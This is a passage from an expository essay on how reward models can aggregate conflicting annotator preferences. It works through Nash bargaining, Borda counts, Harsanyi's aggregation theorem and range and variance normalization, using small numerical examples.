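A more promising repair is to measure how far each person falls short of their own best response. Ana falls short by 2 under A, and Ben falls short by 3 under B, so A has the smaller maximum shortfall. Adding a constant to a person's numbers doesn't change their shortfall, but the unit still matters. If we double Ana's numbers, her shortfall rises to 4 and B wins. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, which grows tenfold when the rewards do. Dividing each shortfall by the value of the person's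 best response removes the effect of the unit but makes the constant matter again. Ana's relative shortfall is 2/5 and Ben's is 3/4, which favors A, but if we add 10 to Ben's numbers, his falls to 3/14 and B wins. Dividing instead by the distance between a person's best and worst responses, a form of range normalization, removes the effects of both the unit and the constant.

Even a common unit and zero don't permit every compromise between the sum and the minimum. Roberts considers a rule that counts utilities of 10 and 10 as just as good as 8 and 14. If the shared unit and zero are both arbitrary, we can halve or double the distances from 10 without changing any information, so the rule must also count 10 and 10 as just as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. A rule can do that only if the shared unit and zero are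 not both arbitrary.

### The product of gains

The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It multiplies people's gains over a chosen status quo, which the table assumes is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. Doubling Ana's numbers doubles both products, so it can't change the winner. Ranking options by this product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of the gains, and doubling a person's gains only adds a constant to that person's logarithms. Caradonna and Raines therefore treat Nash's rule as adding comparable utilities in a different unit, one that counts equal percentage changes in people's gains equally. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if each person's zero is fixed but their unit is arbitrary, the product is the only rule that varies continuously with the numbers, treats people alike, and favors any change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

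This method suits reward models because choice noise no longer affects anyone's weight. If someone chooses twice as decisively, their fitted gains are twice as large for every response, and the factor of two cancels. Comparisons are also enough to estimate the gains if annotators have judged responses against a fixed baseline, such as a refusal. Adding 10 to all of Ben's rewards, including his reward for the refusal, does not change his gains.

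The result then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If a refusal is worth 2.5 to Ana and still 0 to Ben, her gains are 0.5 from A and 2.5 from B. The products of their gains are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, so B wins. Ana has gained influence because she minds a refusal less, much as a negotiator with a good fallback can hold out for more. That makes sense in bargaining, where people can walk away, but it is a strange reason to give someone more say over a language model.

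Nash's rule also ranks only options that everyone prefers to the status quo. In the earlier example, Tom likes the refusal best. If the refusal is the status quo, no response gives him a gain, so the rule has nothing to rank. A cruder rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a head-count rule, avoids this by choosing the option that leaves the fewest people below zero, regardless of how far below they are.

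### Ranks

The best-known rule based on ranks is the Borda count, which gives a response one point for every response that a person ranks below it. With only A and B, the two tie with one point each. Adding a third response, C, can break the tie either way. If Ana values C at 4 and Ben values it at 0, B beats A by 3 points to 2. If Ana values C at 2 and Ben values it at 3, A beats B by 3 points to 2. Ana and Ben value A and B the same in both cases, and C finishes last in both. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the Borda count because the count violates his third condition.

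Roberts reads the Borda count as the rule a utilitarian would use if they knew only people's rankings. This utilitarian has no reason to expect one step in a ranking to be larger than another, so they give every step the same expected size and add up the steps across people. On this reading, the rule still has a common unit, one place in a ranking, and its size depends on which other options are listed.

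d'Aspremont and Gevers give an example of what can go wrong. Three selfish people have equal claims to a cake, but every division on offer gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Suppose the first person's share can be 30%, 10% or nothing. The Borda count gives these divisions 2, 3 and 4 points, so the first person gets nothing. d'Aspremont and Gevers grant that the method may be a decent political procedure, but reject it as a way of judging which outcome is better.

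| Rule | What it needs | Can comparisons supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A common unit | Only if the developer treats everyone's noise as equal |
| Minimum | A common unit and a common zero | No |
| Product of gains | A baseline outcome | Yes, once the developer chooses the baseline |
| Ranks | A list of options | Yes, once the developer chooses the list |

### Ranking a policy by the share of policies it beats

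Alamdari and colleagues extend the use of ranks to whole policies. A policy, such as a language model, gives the probability of each action in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, too many to list in order, so they measure volumes instead. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. A person's expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the person's rewards, so all the policies that are worth the same to Ana lie on a flat slice through the solid. Her score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume on the side of the slice that she likes less, which is the chance that she would prefer the policy to one drawn at random. Doubling her rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change which policies lie on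 each side of a slice, so her scores stay the same.

In the simplest case, a language model answers a single prompt, giving B with probability q and A otherwise. The solid is then a line from q = 0 to q = 1. Ana prefers B, so she likes the policy better than a fraction q of all policies, while Ben, who prefers A, likes it better than a fraction 1 − q. These scores always add up to 1, so a Borda count that adds them ranks all policies equally. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a rule that makes the lowest score as high as possible, which sets q to one half. They prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. The policy at the solid's center of mass guarantees this, because any flat cut through the center leaves at least that share of the volume on each side.

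They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. They then rescaled each person's results to run from worst possible to best possible and computed the Gini index, which is 0 when all the results are equal. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the sum, which almost ignored one person. It was 0.29 for the minimum and 0.02 for both the Borda count and the rule that maximizes the lowest score. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.20, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06, in the same order.

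These results show that the method is robust to arbitrary units, as Alamdari and colleagues designed it to be, but not that it is fairer when the units are meaningful. If one person's penalties were larger because an incident would hurt that person more, it would be right for the sum to give them more weight. The Gini index in the experiment is calculated as if everyone's distance from worst to best were equal, so this extra weight registers as unfairness. The researchers also didn't test the obvious alternative of rescaling each person's returns in the same way before adding them.

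The method therefore ignores how much is at stake for each person. In the one-prompt example, q would still be one half if A were worth 1,000 to Ben instead of 4. With three or more responses, the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's utilities affect how that person ranks policies, but the overall scale of those gaps does not.

The measure of volume replaces the unit. Suppose the language model can phrase response A in two ways that Ana and Ben consider equally good. The solid is now a triangle, and more of its area lies near A. Ana's score becomes 1 − (1 − q)² and Ben's becomes (1 − q)². The two are equal when q is about 0.29. With ten phrasings of A, q falls to about 0.07. The result has moved most of the way to Ben's favorite, although neither person's preferences have changed.

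A language model has far more than ten possible phrasings, and nearly all of its possible policies, by volume, write gibberish. Ana and Ben would both prefer any coherent model to practically all of these policies, so coherent models would all score too close to 100% to tell apart by sampling. In the warehouse experiment, Alamdari and colleagues estimated scores from 500,000 random policies. For a language model, a developer would have to sample from a narrower set of sensible policies, and the makeup of that set would determine how large a loss to Ben outweighs Ana's gain.

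## Harsanyi's theorem and whether learned rewards meet its conditions

A developer can appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's utilities instead of protecting the worst-off or counting ranks. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered someone who ranks risky options on behalf of a group. If that person ranks them coherently and never overrules a unanimous group, the ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this as the usual technical argument for aligning AI systems with people's combined preferences.

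### The premises

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. A language model that samples its response at random is therefore a lottery over responses.

Harsanyi assumed that every individual obeys expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Such a person can rank any two lotteries, and a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference. The person's preferences also satisfy independence. If Ines prefers lottery p to lottery q, she prefers a coin toss between p and some other lottery r to a coin toss between q and r, since the tosses differ only in whether she might get p or q. People who meet these conditions behave as if they gave each outcome a number and ranked lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

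Lotteries also let us measure Ines's utilities. We can assign a utility of 0 to the refusal, her worst response, and 1 to the direct answer, her best. We then ask her what chance of the direct answer, with the refusal otherwise, would be as good to her as the hedged answer for certain. If she says one in four, the hedged answer has a utility of 0.25. The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, so her choices determine her utilities only up to scale and shift.

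Harsanyi also assumed that the social ranking, here the developer's ranking of possible language models, obeys expected utility theory and respects unanimity. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two versions of the unanimity condition. Under Pareto indifference, society is indifferent between two lotteries p and q whenever every individual is. Strong Pareto adds that society prefers p to q if at least one person does and nobody prefers q.

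Write v_i(p) for the utility that person i expects from lottery p, and v(p) for the social utility of p. The conclusion is that

v(p) = a_1·v_1(p) + a_2·v_2(p) + … + a_n·v_n(p) + b

where the weights a_i and the constant b are the same for every lottery. Under Strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive.

### Why only a weighted sum survives

If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is society. Social utility can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities, so v(p) = F(v_1(p), …, v_n(p)) for some function F. If a fair coin toss decides between lotteries p and q, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities from p and q. Social utility is also halfway between its values for p and q, because society obeys expected utility theory too. F must therefore map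 the midpoint of any two lists to the midpoint of their social values. The same reasoning applies to a biased coin, with weighted averages in place of midpoints. F therefore has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant.

To see how a curved function fails, suppose a developer ranks lotteries by the expected product of two people's utilities. Outcome X gives them 2 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 2, and Z gives them 1 each. Both people expect 1 from a coin toss between X and Y, so they are indifferent between the toss and Z. The developer prefers Z, because the product is 1 for Z and 0 for both X and Y.

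The premises can also rule out a compromise such as the hedged answer. Ines valued the direct answer, the hedged answer and the refusal at 4, 1 and 0, while Tom valued them at 0, 1 and 3. If these are lottery utilities, a coin toss between the direct answer and the refusal has an expected utility of 2 for Ines and 1.5 for Tom, so both prefer it to the hedged answer, which each values at 1. A developer who ranked the hedged answer above both alternatives would also have to rank it above the toss, against both people's preferences.

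In this example, only the requirement that weights be positive restricts which expected-utility rankings are possible. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if individual preferences are diverse enough, a linear combination of them can express any ranking that obeys expected utility theory. Even the hedged answer comes first if Ines's weight is −0.6 and Tom's is −0.8.

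The weights also aren't always unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin discuss a case where a third person's utility is the sum of the first two people's. Adding all three utilities then gives the same result as doubling the third person's and ignoring the others. With nine responses to a prompt, at most eight people can have independent utilities, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. So a developer who knew the utilities of all 40 InstructGPT contractors and the exact social utilities of nine responses still couldn't work out how much weight each contractor had received.

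*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which social utility is close to a weighted sum of individual utilities if the Pareto principle nearly holds.

A more serious objection is to the assumption that the social ranking obeys expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that it might be fairer to toss a coin for a benefit than to give it outright to one of two people with equal claims. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either one. Standard RLHF departs from the theory in a similar way, though not for the sake of fairness. If two responses have equal rewards and are equally likely under the starting model, the penalty for moving away from that model makes an even mixture of the two score higher than always giving the same one.

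### Weights without a unit

Doubling all of Tom's utilities changes none of his preferences over lotteries. If social utility was the sum of Ines's and Tom's utilities, keeping the same social ranking now requires giving Tom's doubled utilities a weight of one half. Harsanyi's theorem shows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but many weights are consistent with its premises, so it doesn't settle how to compare Ines's units with Tom's. A developer who weights them equally still chooses the direct answer, and one who doubles Tom's weight still chooses the refusal, though both satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

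Equal weights require a further premise. One candidate is anonymity, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when two people exchange utility functions. But an exchange makes sense only after somebody has chosen a scale for each person, and doubling one person's utilities before the exchange would change what anonymity requires.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights with a thought experiment about an impartial observer, who has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society. A rational observer who might be Ines or Tom would maximize the average of their utilities. But the observer must then compare being Ines and getting a direct answer with being Tom and getting a refusal, which is the comparison that was missing. Greaves defends Harsanyi against other objections in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but accepts that his theorems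 support at most a weighted sum.

### Sure responses and random ones

Annotators choose between two finished responses and are never asked to choose between lotteries. Yet developers judge a language model by its expected reward over the responses it randomly generates. This average represents what people want only if the sizes of the reward differences match the risks people would accept.

Suppose an annotator, Lena, judges three wedding toasts. She likes the dull one least, the warm one more and the risqué one best. The table shows the rewards fitted to her comparisons and the utilities she would reveal by choosing between lotteries.

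| | Dull | Warm | Risqué | Even gamble on dull and risqué |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lottery utility | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both rows put the toasts in the same order, but the warm toast ranks above the gamble under the learned rewards and below it under the lottery utilities. The learned gaps reflect how consistently Lena picks one toast over another, which doesn't show whether she would risk a dull toast for a chance at a risqué one.

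The most common choice model in AI research, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, extends the Bradley–Terry model to lotteries by using each option's expected utility. If this model held with the same amount of noise for lotteries as for sure responses, Lena's learned rewards would also be her lottery utilities, and she would choose the warm toast over the gamble 62% of the time. A dataset of only sure responses can't test this prediction.

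A developer could test it by asking Lena to choose between two assistants, one that always writes the warm toast and one that writes the dull or the risqué toast with equal probability. Her choices support the learned rewards if she usually picks the first assistant, and the lottery utilities if she usually picks the second. Varying the second assistant's odds would give a more precise answer. She should be indifferent when its chance of writing the risqué toast is 67% if the learned rewards are right, or 40% if the lottery utilities are.

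The test could also show that neither row is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people misjudge high and low probabilities and may regard some options as incomparable. To check for this, the developer could offer Lena the same two assistants again, with a 50% chance that whichever she chooses writes nothing. If this reversed her preference, she would violate independence, and no set of lottery utilities would describe her choices.

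The difference between the two rows affects the finished language model. The lottery utilities become 0, 1.2 and 3 when stretched to cover the same range as the rewards. If the three toasts are equally likely at the start and β in the training formula is 1, a model trained on the learned rewards writes the warm toast 26% of the time, compared with 14% for a model trained on the stretched lottery utilities.

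The difference can also change the outcome when two people's preferences conflict. Suppose Omar values the dull, warm and risqué toasts at 2, 1.5 and 0, in units comparable with Lena's. If we use her learned rewards, the warm toast has the highest total, at 3.5 against 3 for the risqué one. If we use her stretched lottery utilities, the risqué toast wins by 3 to 2.7. Lena's best and worst toasts are 3 units apart in both cases, so the result changed even though her overall scale did not.

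Learned rewards can break Harsanyi's unanimity premise even when all users have the same preferences. If every user were like Lena, they would all prefer a 50-50 gamble between the dull and risqué toasts to the warm toast. But a developer who added up the users' learned rewards would rank the warm toast above the gamble.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. A language model's random choice of response can meet this condition, because the developer can compute or estimate the probabilities and publish them. But people also care about what happens after someone reads a response, such as whether the medicine it recommends works, and they may disagree about how likely that is.

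Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds when people differ in their probabilities as well as their utilities. Mongin (1995) shows in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that if these are sufficiently diverse, the only rules that meet weak unanimity conditions make one person a dictator. He also shows that under Strong Pareto, no rule works unless people share either their utilities or their probabilities.

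*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

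A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. The cake's color doesn't affect anyone's utility, so a weight high enough to make the robot give Alice a whole red cake would also stop it from giving Bob a whole green one. The weights have to change with the evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the color it sees. If the cake is red, Alice then has nine times Bob's weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) states the general rule that the machine should use each person's own beliefs to estimate how good a decision is for them, and shift weight toward whoever better predicts its observations.

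Alice and Bob both like the plan only because each expects to win the bet, so it is doubtful whether this kind of unanimity deserves respect. The plan produces a total utility of 30 whatever the color, while an even split would produce 40. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore restrict the Pareto condition to cases in which people agree about the relevant probabilities. Society's utility is then again a linear combination of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities.

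A developer can formally avoid the impossibility by treating the text of a response as the final outcome. Each annotator's beliefs then become part of their utility for the text. Someone who thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will value the answer that names him, and the sum of utilities will count this mistake as a taste. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their empirical beliefs, and comparison data doesn't separate the two.

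### Whether lottery utilities measure welfare

Even if a developer measured everyone's lottery utilities and everyone agreed on the facts, Amartya Sen's objection to calling the result utilitarian would still apply. Suppose the warm toast gives Lena two thirds of the benefit of the risqué one, and she likes the gamble only because she enjoys taking risks. The utility of 0.4 would then accurately predict her choices between lotteries but understate how much good the warm toast does her. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up the good, and Sen complained in 1986 that Harsanyi's result contained "no independent concept of individual utilities" for society to add up.

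John Weymark, who examined the dispute in 1991, made the related point that the weighted sum depends on how we choose to represent preferences numerically. Expected utility theory begins with a ranking of lotteries. An analyst usually represents the ranking by expected utility, but if expected utility is positive, its square or any other increasing function of it would represent the ranking equally well. If we used the squares to represent individuals' preferences, social utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the individual numbers, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

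Harsanyi replied that Sen would have society follow the utilitarian formula but refuse to call it utilitarian, which he described as camouflage. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks Harsanyi was right to resist Sen's objection, though he never quite answered it. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one particular numerical scale, so there was no earlier scale that lottery utilities could fail to match, and Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise in his own way.

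Learned rewards and lottery utilities produce different language models, so the choice between them is not just a matter of terminology. A developer who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank language models by a weighted sum of lottery utilities, whether or not those utilities should be called welfare. Someone who instead sums a different measure of each user's good must be willing to overrule a million users like Lena who all prefer the gamble. That may be defensible if people take foolish risks, but it means rejecting the unanimity premise.

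Fleurbaey and Mongin turn this idea into a proof. They imagine a utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Suppose everyone's lottery utility were the square of their welfare. The utilitarian prefers an outcome that gives two people a welfare of 2 each to one that gives either of them 3 and the other 0. By Harsanyi's theorem, the same ranking must follow a weighted sum of the squares, with some positive weights a and b. Then 4a + 4b would have to exceed both 9a and 9b, which is impossible for positive weights.

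Fleurbaey and Mongin's general result is that lottery utility must equal welfare up to scale and shift. Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which they acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

The proof needs a continuous range of outcomes and enough variety in people's utilities. If all the outcomes are shared, as they are when everyone uses the same language model, the variety condition fails whenever two people have exactly the same utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin relax this condition in an appendix, but the weights may then be neither unique nor positive. A utilitarian could also challenge the assumption about extending the ranking to lotteries. If they believe that Lena gambles against her own interests, they would rank lotteries by expected total welfare and ignore her taste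 for risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian theorist who would defend this position.

Weymark returned to the debate in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), which considers replies based on measurement theory. He conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think this feature settled the normative question in Harsanyi's favor.

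### A common unit for the sum

Caradonna and Raines respond to the charge that lottery utilities are an arbitrary choice of numbers by asking which numbers could share a unit. They define a unit by a transfer, an operation that adds an amount t of something to any option. It must be possible to describe the transfer without mentioning anyone's preferences. Write φ_t(x) for the option x after the transfer. People's utilities have a common unit if

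u_i(φ_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t

for every person i, every option x and every feasible amount t. In the simplest case, the transfer is money. If each additional dollar adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, the dollar is a common unit.

With lotteries, a transfer can move probability from some outcomes to others. Suppose a transfer for Ines and Tom moves probability from the hedged answer to an even mixture of the direct answer and the refusal. Replacing the hedged answer completely would raise Ines's expected utility from 1 to 2 and Tom's from 1 to 1.5. If these gains are treated as equal, Tom's numbers must count double, and the refusal wins. If the mixture instead has a 40% chance of the direct answer and a 60% chance of the refusal, Ines gains 0.6 and Tom gains 0.8. Treating those gains as equal makes each of Tom's units count for three quarters of one of hers, and the direct answer beats the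 refusal by 4 to 2.25.

Both transfers satisfy the definition. Caradonna and Raines conclude that Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate because probability can usually be moved in many directions that benefit everybody, and each direction implies its own weights.

They then show that two other well-known rules are also sums of utilities with a common unit. In their example, the outcomes are money prizes, so everyone agrees on the best and the worst. If the transfer moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest, everyone's utilities have the same range. Adding them is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to a common range before summing. The transfer can instead multiply the probability of every prize except the smallest by the same factor, e^t, taking the added probability from the smallest prize. This multiplies everyone's expected gain over the smallest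 prize by e^t, so the logarithm of the gain rises by t. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as Nash's product of gains.

Caradonna and Raines prove that when a group's preferences over lotteries vary enough, only these two kinds of transfer and their combinations give a common unit. The squares of lottery utilities, for example, have no common unit. This answers Weymark's question about why anyone should add lottery utilities rather than some other function of them, but it doesn't answer Sen, who could accept that a transfer raises two people's utility numbers equally and still doubt that it does them equal good.

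The definition also requires that everyone benefit from the transfer, so it provides no common unit when people's preferences are directly opposed. For example, if Ines and Tom's only options were the direct answer and the refusal, any shift of probability toward one option would make one of them better off and the other worse off.

### How alignment researchers use the theorem

Some researchers cite Harsanyi to justify what a reward model should estimate. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a way to learn the population's average utility from majority choices. In an appendix, the researchers list Harsanyi's premises, including symmetric treatment of users, and conclude that a reward function should add users' utilities. They note in a footnote that the paper's utilities are for deterministic outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries. On the same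 page, they define the trained language model as one that maximizes expected utility over random responses, minus the usual penalty.

Lena's toasts illustrate this gap. Aouad and colleagues assume random errors of the same size for every user, so their utilities are in units of choice noise. Averaging these utilities over users and random responses may be a reasonable policy, but Harsanyi's theorem supports it only if the utilities also describe which lotteries people would choose. Treating users equally doesn't strengthen the case for averaging until someone has defended equal noise as the right way to compare users.

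Aouad and colleagues also aim to recover only the order of the average utilities. They acknowledge that two utility functions with the same order generally lead to different trained models. The order is enough if the language model always gives the highest-scoring response. If utility is a linear function of a response's features, their method recovers the ratios of the features' coefficients. These ratios determine which models training can produce as the strength of the penalty varies. Even then, the ratios describe how users choose between responses they are certain to get.

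Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, and that annotators often report something else. Better data about lotteries wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers might indicate how much enjoyment the model would provide, but not whether the same users think the developer should release it, considering the law and authors' interests.

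Annotators' judgments of harmfulness are tied even less closely to their own welfare. If most annotators don't recognize an antisemitic trope, it will score as acceptable in a sum that gives everyone equal weight, although the people it harms have far more at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to those whom a harm affects most directly, or in some cases letting the person with the strongest objection decide. They accept that we can sometimes compare people's interests, since one person's serious illness plainly matters more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they argue that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide, and they would rather align AI systems with standards that the people concerned have negotiated.

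Harsanyi's theorem does not require preferences to be selfish. It holds for any rankings of lotteries that satisfy its premises, including rankings by harmfulness. But the sum of such rankings would combine annotators' opinions about harm, and each annotator's weight would measure how much their opinion influences the result. A contractor who marks a refusal as less harmful may be following the company's guidelines, with nothing to gain or lose from the response that users eventually see.

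## Range, variance and other normalization rules

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. A developer can set the weights without collecting more data by normalizing, which means rescaling each person's rewards until some statistic, such as the difference between their highest and lowest rewards, is the same for everyone. As with Nash's product of gains, choice noise then no longer affects anyone's weight. The developer still has to choose the statistic, and the option that wins can depend on that choice.

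### Four formulas

Let r_i(x) be the reward that a model fitted to person i's choices assigns to response x, and suppose there are m equally weighted responses. Let min_i, max_i and mean_i be the lowest, highest and average of person i's rewards, and let sd_i be their standard deviation, √(Σ(r_i(x) − mean_i)² / m).

| Rule | Normalized reward of x | What is then equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
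| Range | (r_i(x) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i) | Worst is 0, best is 1 |
| Variance | (r_i(x) − mean_i) / sd_i | Standard deviation is 1 |
| Fixed sum | (r_i(x) − min_i) / Σ(r_i(y) − min_i) | Worst is 0, rewards add up to 1 |
| Fixed length | (r_i(x) − min_i) / √Σ(r_i(y) − min_i)² | Worst is 0, squared rewards add up to 1 |

The sums in the last two rows run over all m responses y. The subtractions don't affect which response has the highest total, but the denominators determine how much weight each person's rewards get. The fixed-length rule treats each person's rewards as a vector and scales all the vectors to the same length. It needs a zero point, which the table sets at the person's worst response. If zero were set at the person's average reward instead, the length would be √m times the standard deviation, and the rule would be equivalent to variance normalization.

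With Ines's original utilities (4, 1 and 0) and Tom's (0, 1 and 3), the direct answer beats the refusal if one of Tom's units counts for less than 4/3 of one of hers. Range normalization makes it count for exactly 4/3, so the two answers tie. Variance normalization makes it count for 1.36, so the refusal wins. The direct answer wins under the fixed-sum rule (1.25) and the fixed-length rule (1.30). When each of two people likes best what the other likes least, range normalization always produces a tie between those two options, however strongly either person feels.

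### Ten people against eleven

The rules differ more visibly in a larger group. Suppose there are four responses, A, B, C and D. Ten people value only A, so their rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). Eleven people value only C and D, and value them equally, so their rewards are (0, 0, 1, 1).

Range normalization leaves these numbers as they are. A scores 10 and C and D score 11 each, so C and D tie for first. Variance normalization divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is 0.433 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A then scores 10/0.433 = 23.1 and C and D score 11/0.5 = 22 each, so A wins. A also wins under a fixed sum, because each person in the second group splits one point evenly between C and D, which gives them 5.5 each against 10 for A.

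| Rule | Support for A | Support for C | Size of second group needed to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Variance | 23.1 | 22 | 12 |
| Fixed length | 10 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Fixed sum | 10 | 5.5 | 21 |

In general, people with one rare favorite gain from the variance and fixed-sum rules. If someone likes a share p of the responses equally and the rest not at all, variance normalization sets the utility gap between the two groups at 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 if they like half of the responses, about 3.3 if they like a tenth and about 10 if they like a hundredth. One person who likes only one response in a hundred offsets about five people who each like half of them. The gap also depends on which responses the developer includes, because that choice changes p.

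The formula gives the same answer for p and 1 − p, so people who dislike only one option gain as much from variance normalization as people who like only one. Someone with rewards of (0, 1, 1, 1), who dislikes only A, has a gap of 2.31, the same as someone who likes only A. Under the fixed-sum rule, the first person's gap is one third and the second's is 1, so it takes more than three people who dislike only A to outweigh one who likes only A.

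Amartya Sen mentioned the fixed-sum rule in 1970 to show that range normalization was not the only rule that looked fair. The rule is appealing because it gives everyone the same number of points to distribute. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject it for treating likes and dislikes unevenly. They argue that when one set of preferences is the reverse of another, the differences within each should count equally. They also reject a rule suggested by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, which equalizes the distance from a person's average utility to their highest, because it has the opposite bias. The fixed-sum rule's bias seems particularly unfortunate for a language model, since many serious complaints are about one bad response among several acceptable ones.

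### The case for range normalization

Relative utilitarianism adds up utilities that have been range-normalized to a 0–1 scale. The origin of this scale is unclear. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces it as far back as Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 credited it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan.

The best-known defense is a theorem by Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from the argument that evidence about strength of preference has to come from comparisons with other options. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents the group's ranking from using such comparisons. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by dropping the requirement that the group's ranking ignore changes in the intensity of people's preferences. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule for ranking lotteries that meets the weakened conditions. Dhillon (1995),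 in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, had reached the same rule by extending the Pareto principle and adding anonymity and a weak form of independence. A later counterexample to one of the results in the published version leaves it open whether that proof works.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, take a shorter route from Harsanyi's premises. They measure strength of preference by differences in probability. Ines regards the hedged answer as equivalent to a 25% chance of her best response, so her preference for the direct answer over the hedged one has a strength of 0.75. They add one axiom, impartiality, which requires society to be indifferent to a change if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength about it and everybody else is indifferent.

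By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, which we can write on the 0–1 scale. Suppose a change raises one person's utility by 0.2, lowers another's by 0.2 and affects nobody else's. Social utility then changes by 0.2 times the difference between the two people's weights. Impartiality requires this change to be zero, so the two weights are equal. The same argument applies to any other pair, so everyone has the same weight.

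The proof needs such a change to exist for every pair. Karni and Weymark guarantee this by assuming that, for each person, there are two lotteries where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. With four responses, at most three people can meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the 21 people in the example. A developer with dozens of annotators and a few responses per prompt could meet the condition only by considering many prompts together.

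The axiom also assumes much of what a skeptic would dispute. It is only as persuasive as the claim that a 20-point change in the chance of one's best response matters equally to everyone. Karni and Weymark don't claim to have measured this. They treat people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. They explicitly do not claim that their result is a compelling argument for using the rule. One drawback they mention is that adding a response that only one person loves can reverse the group's ranking of two existing ones.

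The theorems are about lottery utilities, and rewards fitted to comparisons need not be lottery utilities, as Lena's toasts showed. The range also depends on a person's two most extreme responses, which are often the hardest to estimate. Suppose Ines prefers one sensible response to another with a fitted gap of 1. She compares a third response, which is gibberish, only with the worse of the two, and always rejects it. If the developer adds half a win and half a loss to each pair's record, the gibberish ends up about 3.0 below the worse sensible response after ten comparisons and 5.3 below it after a hundred. Her range grows from 4.0 to 6.3, and her normalized gap between the two sensible responses shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Rejecting the gibberish ninety more times has therefore reduced her influence over the choice between the sensible responses.

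### Equal variance as an equal say

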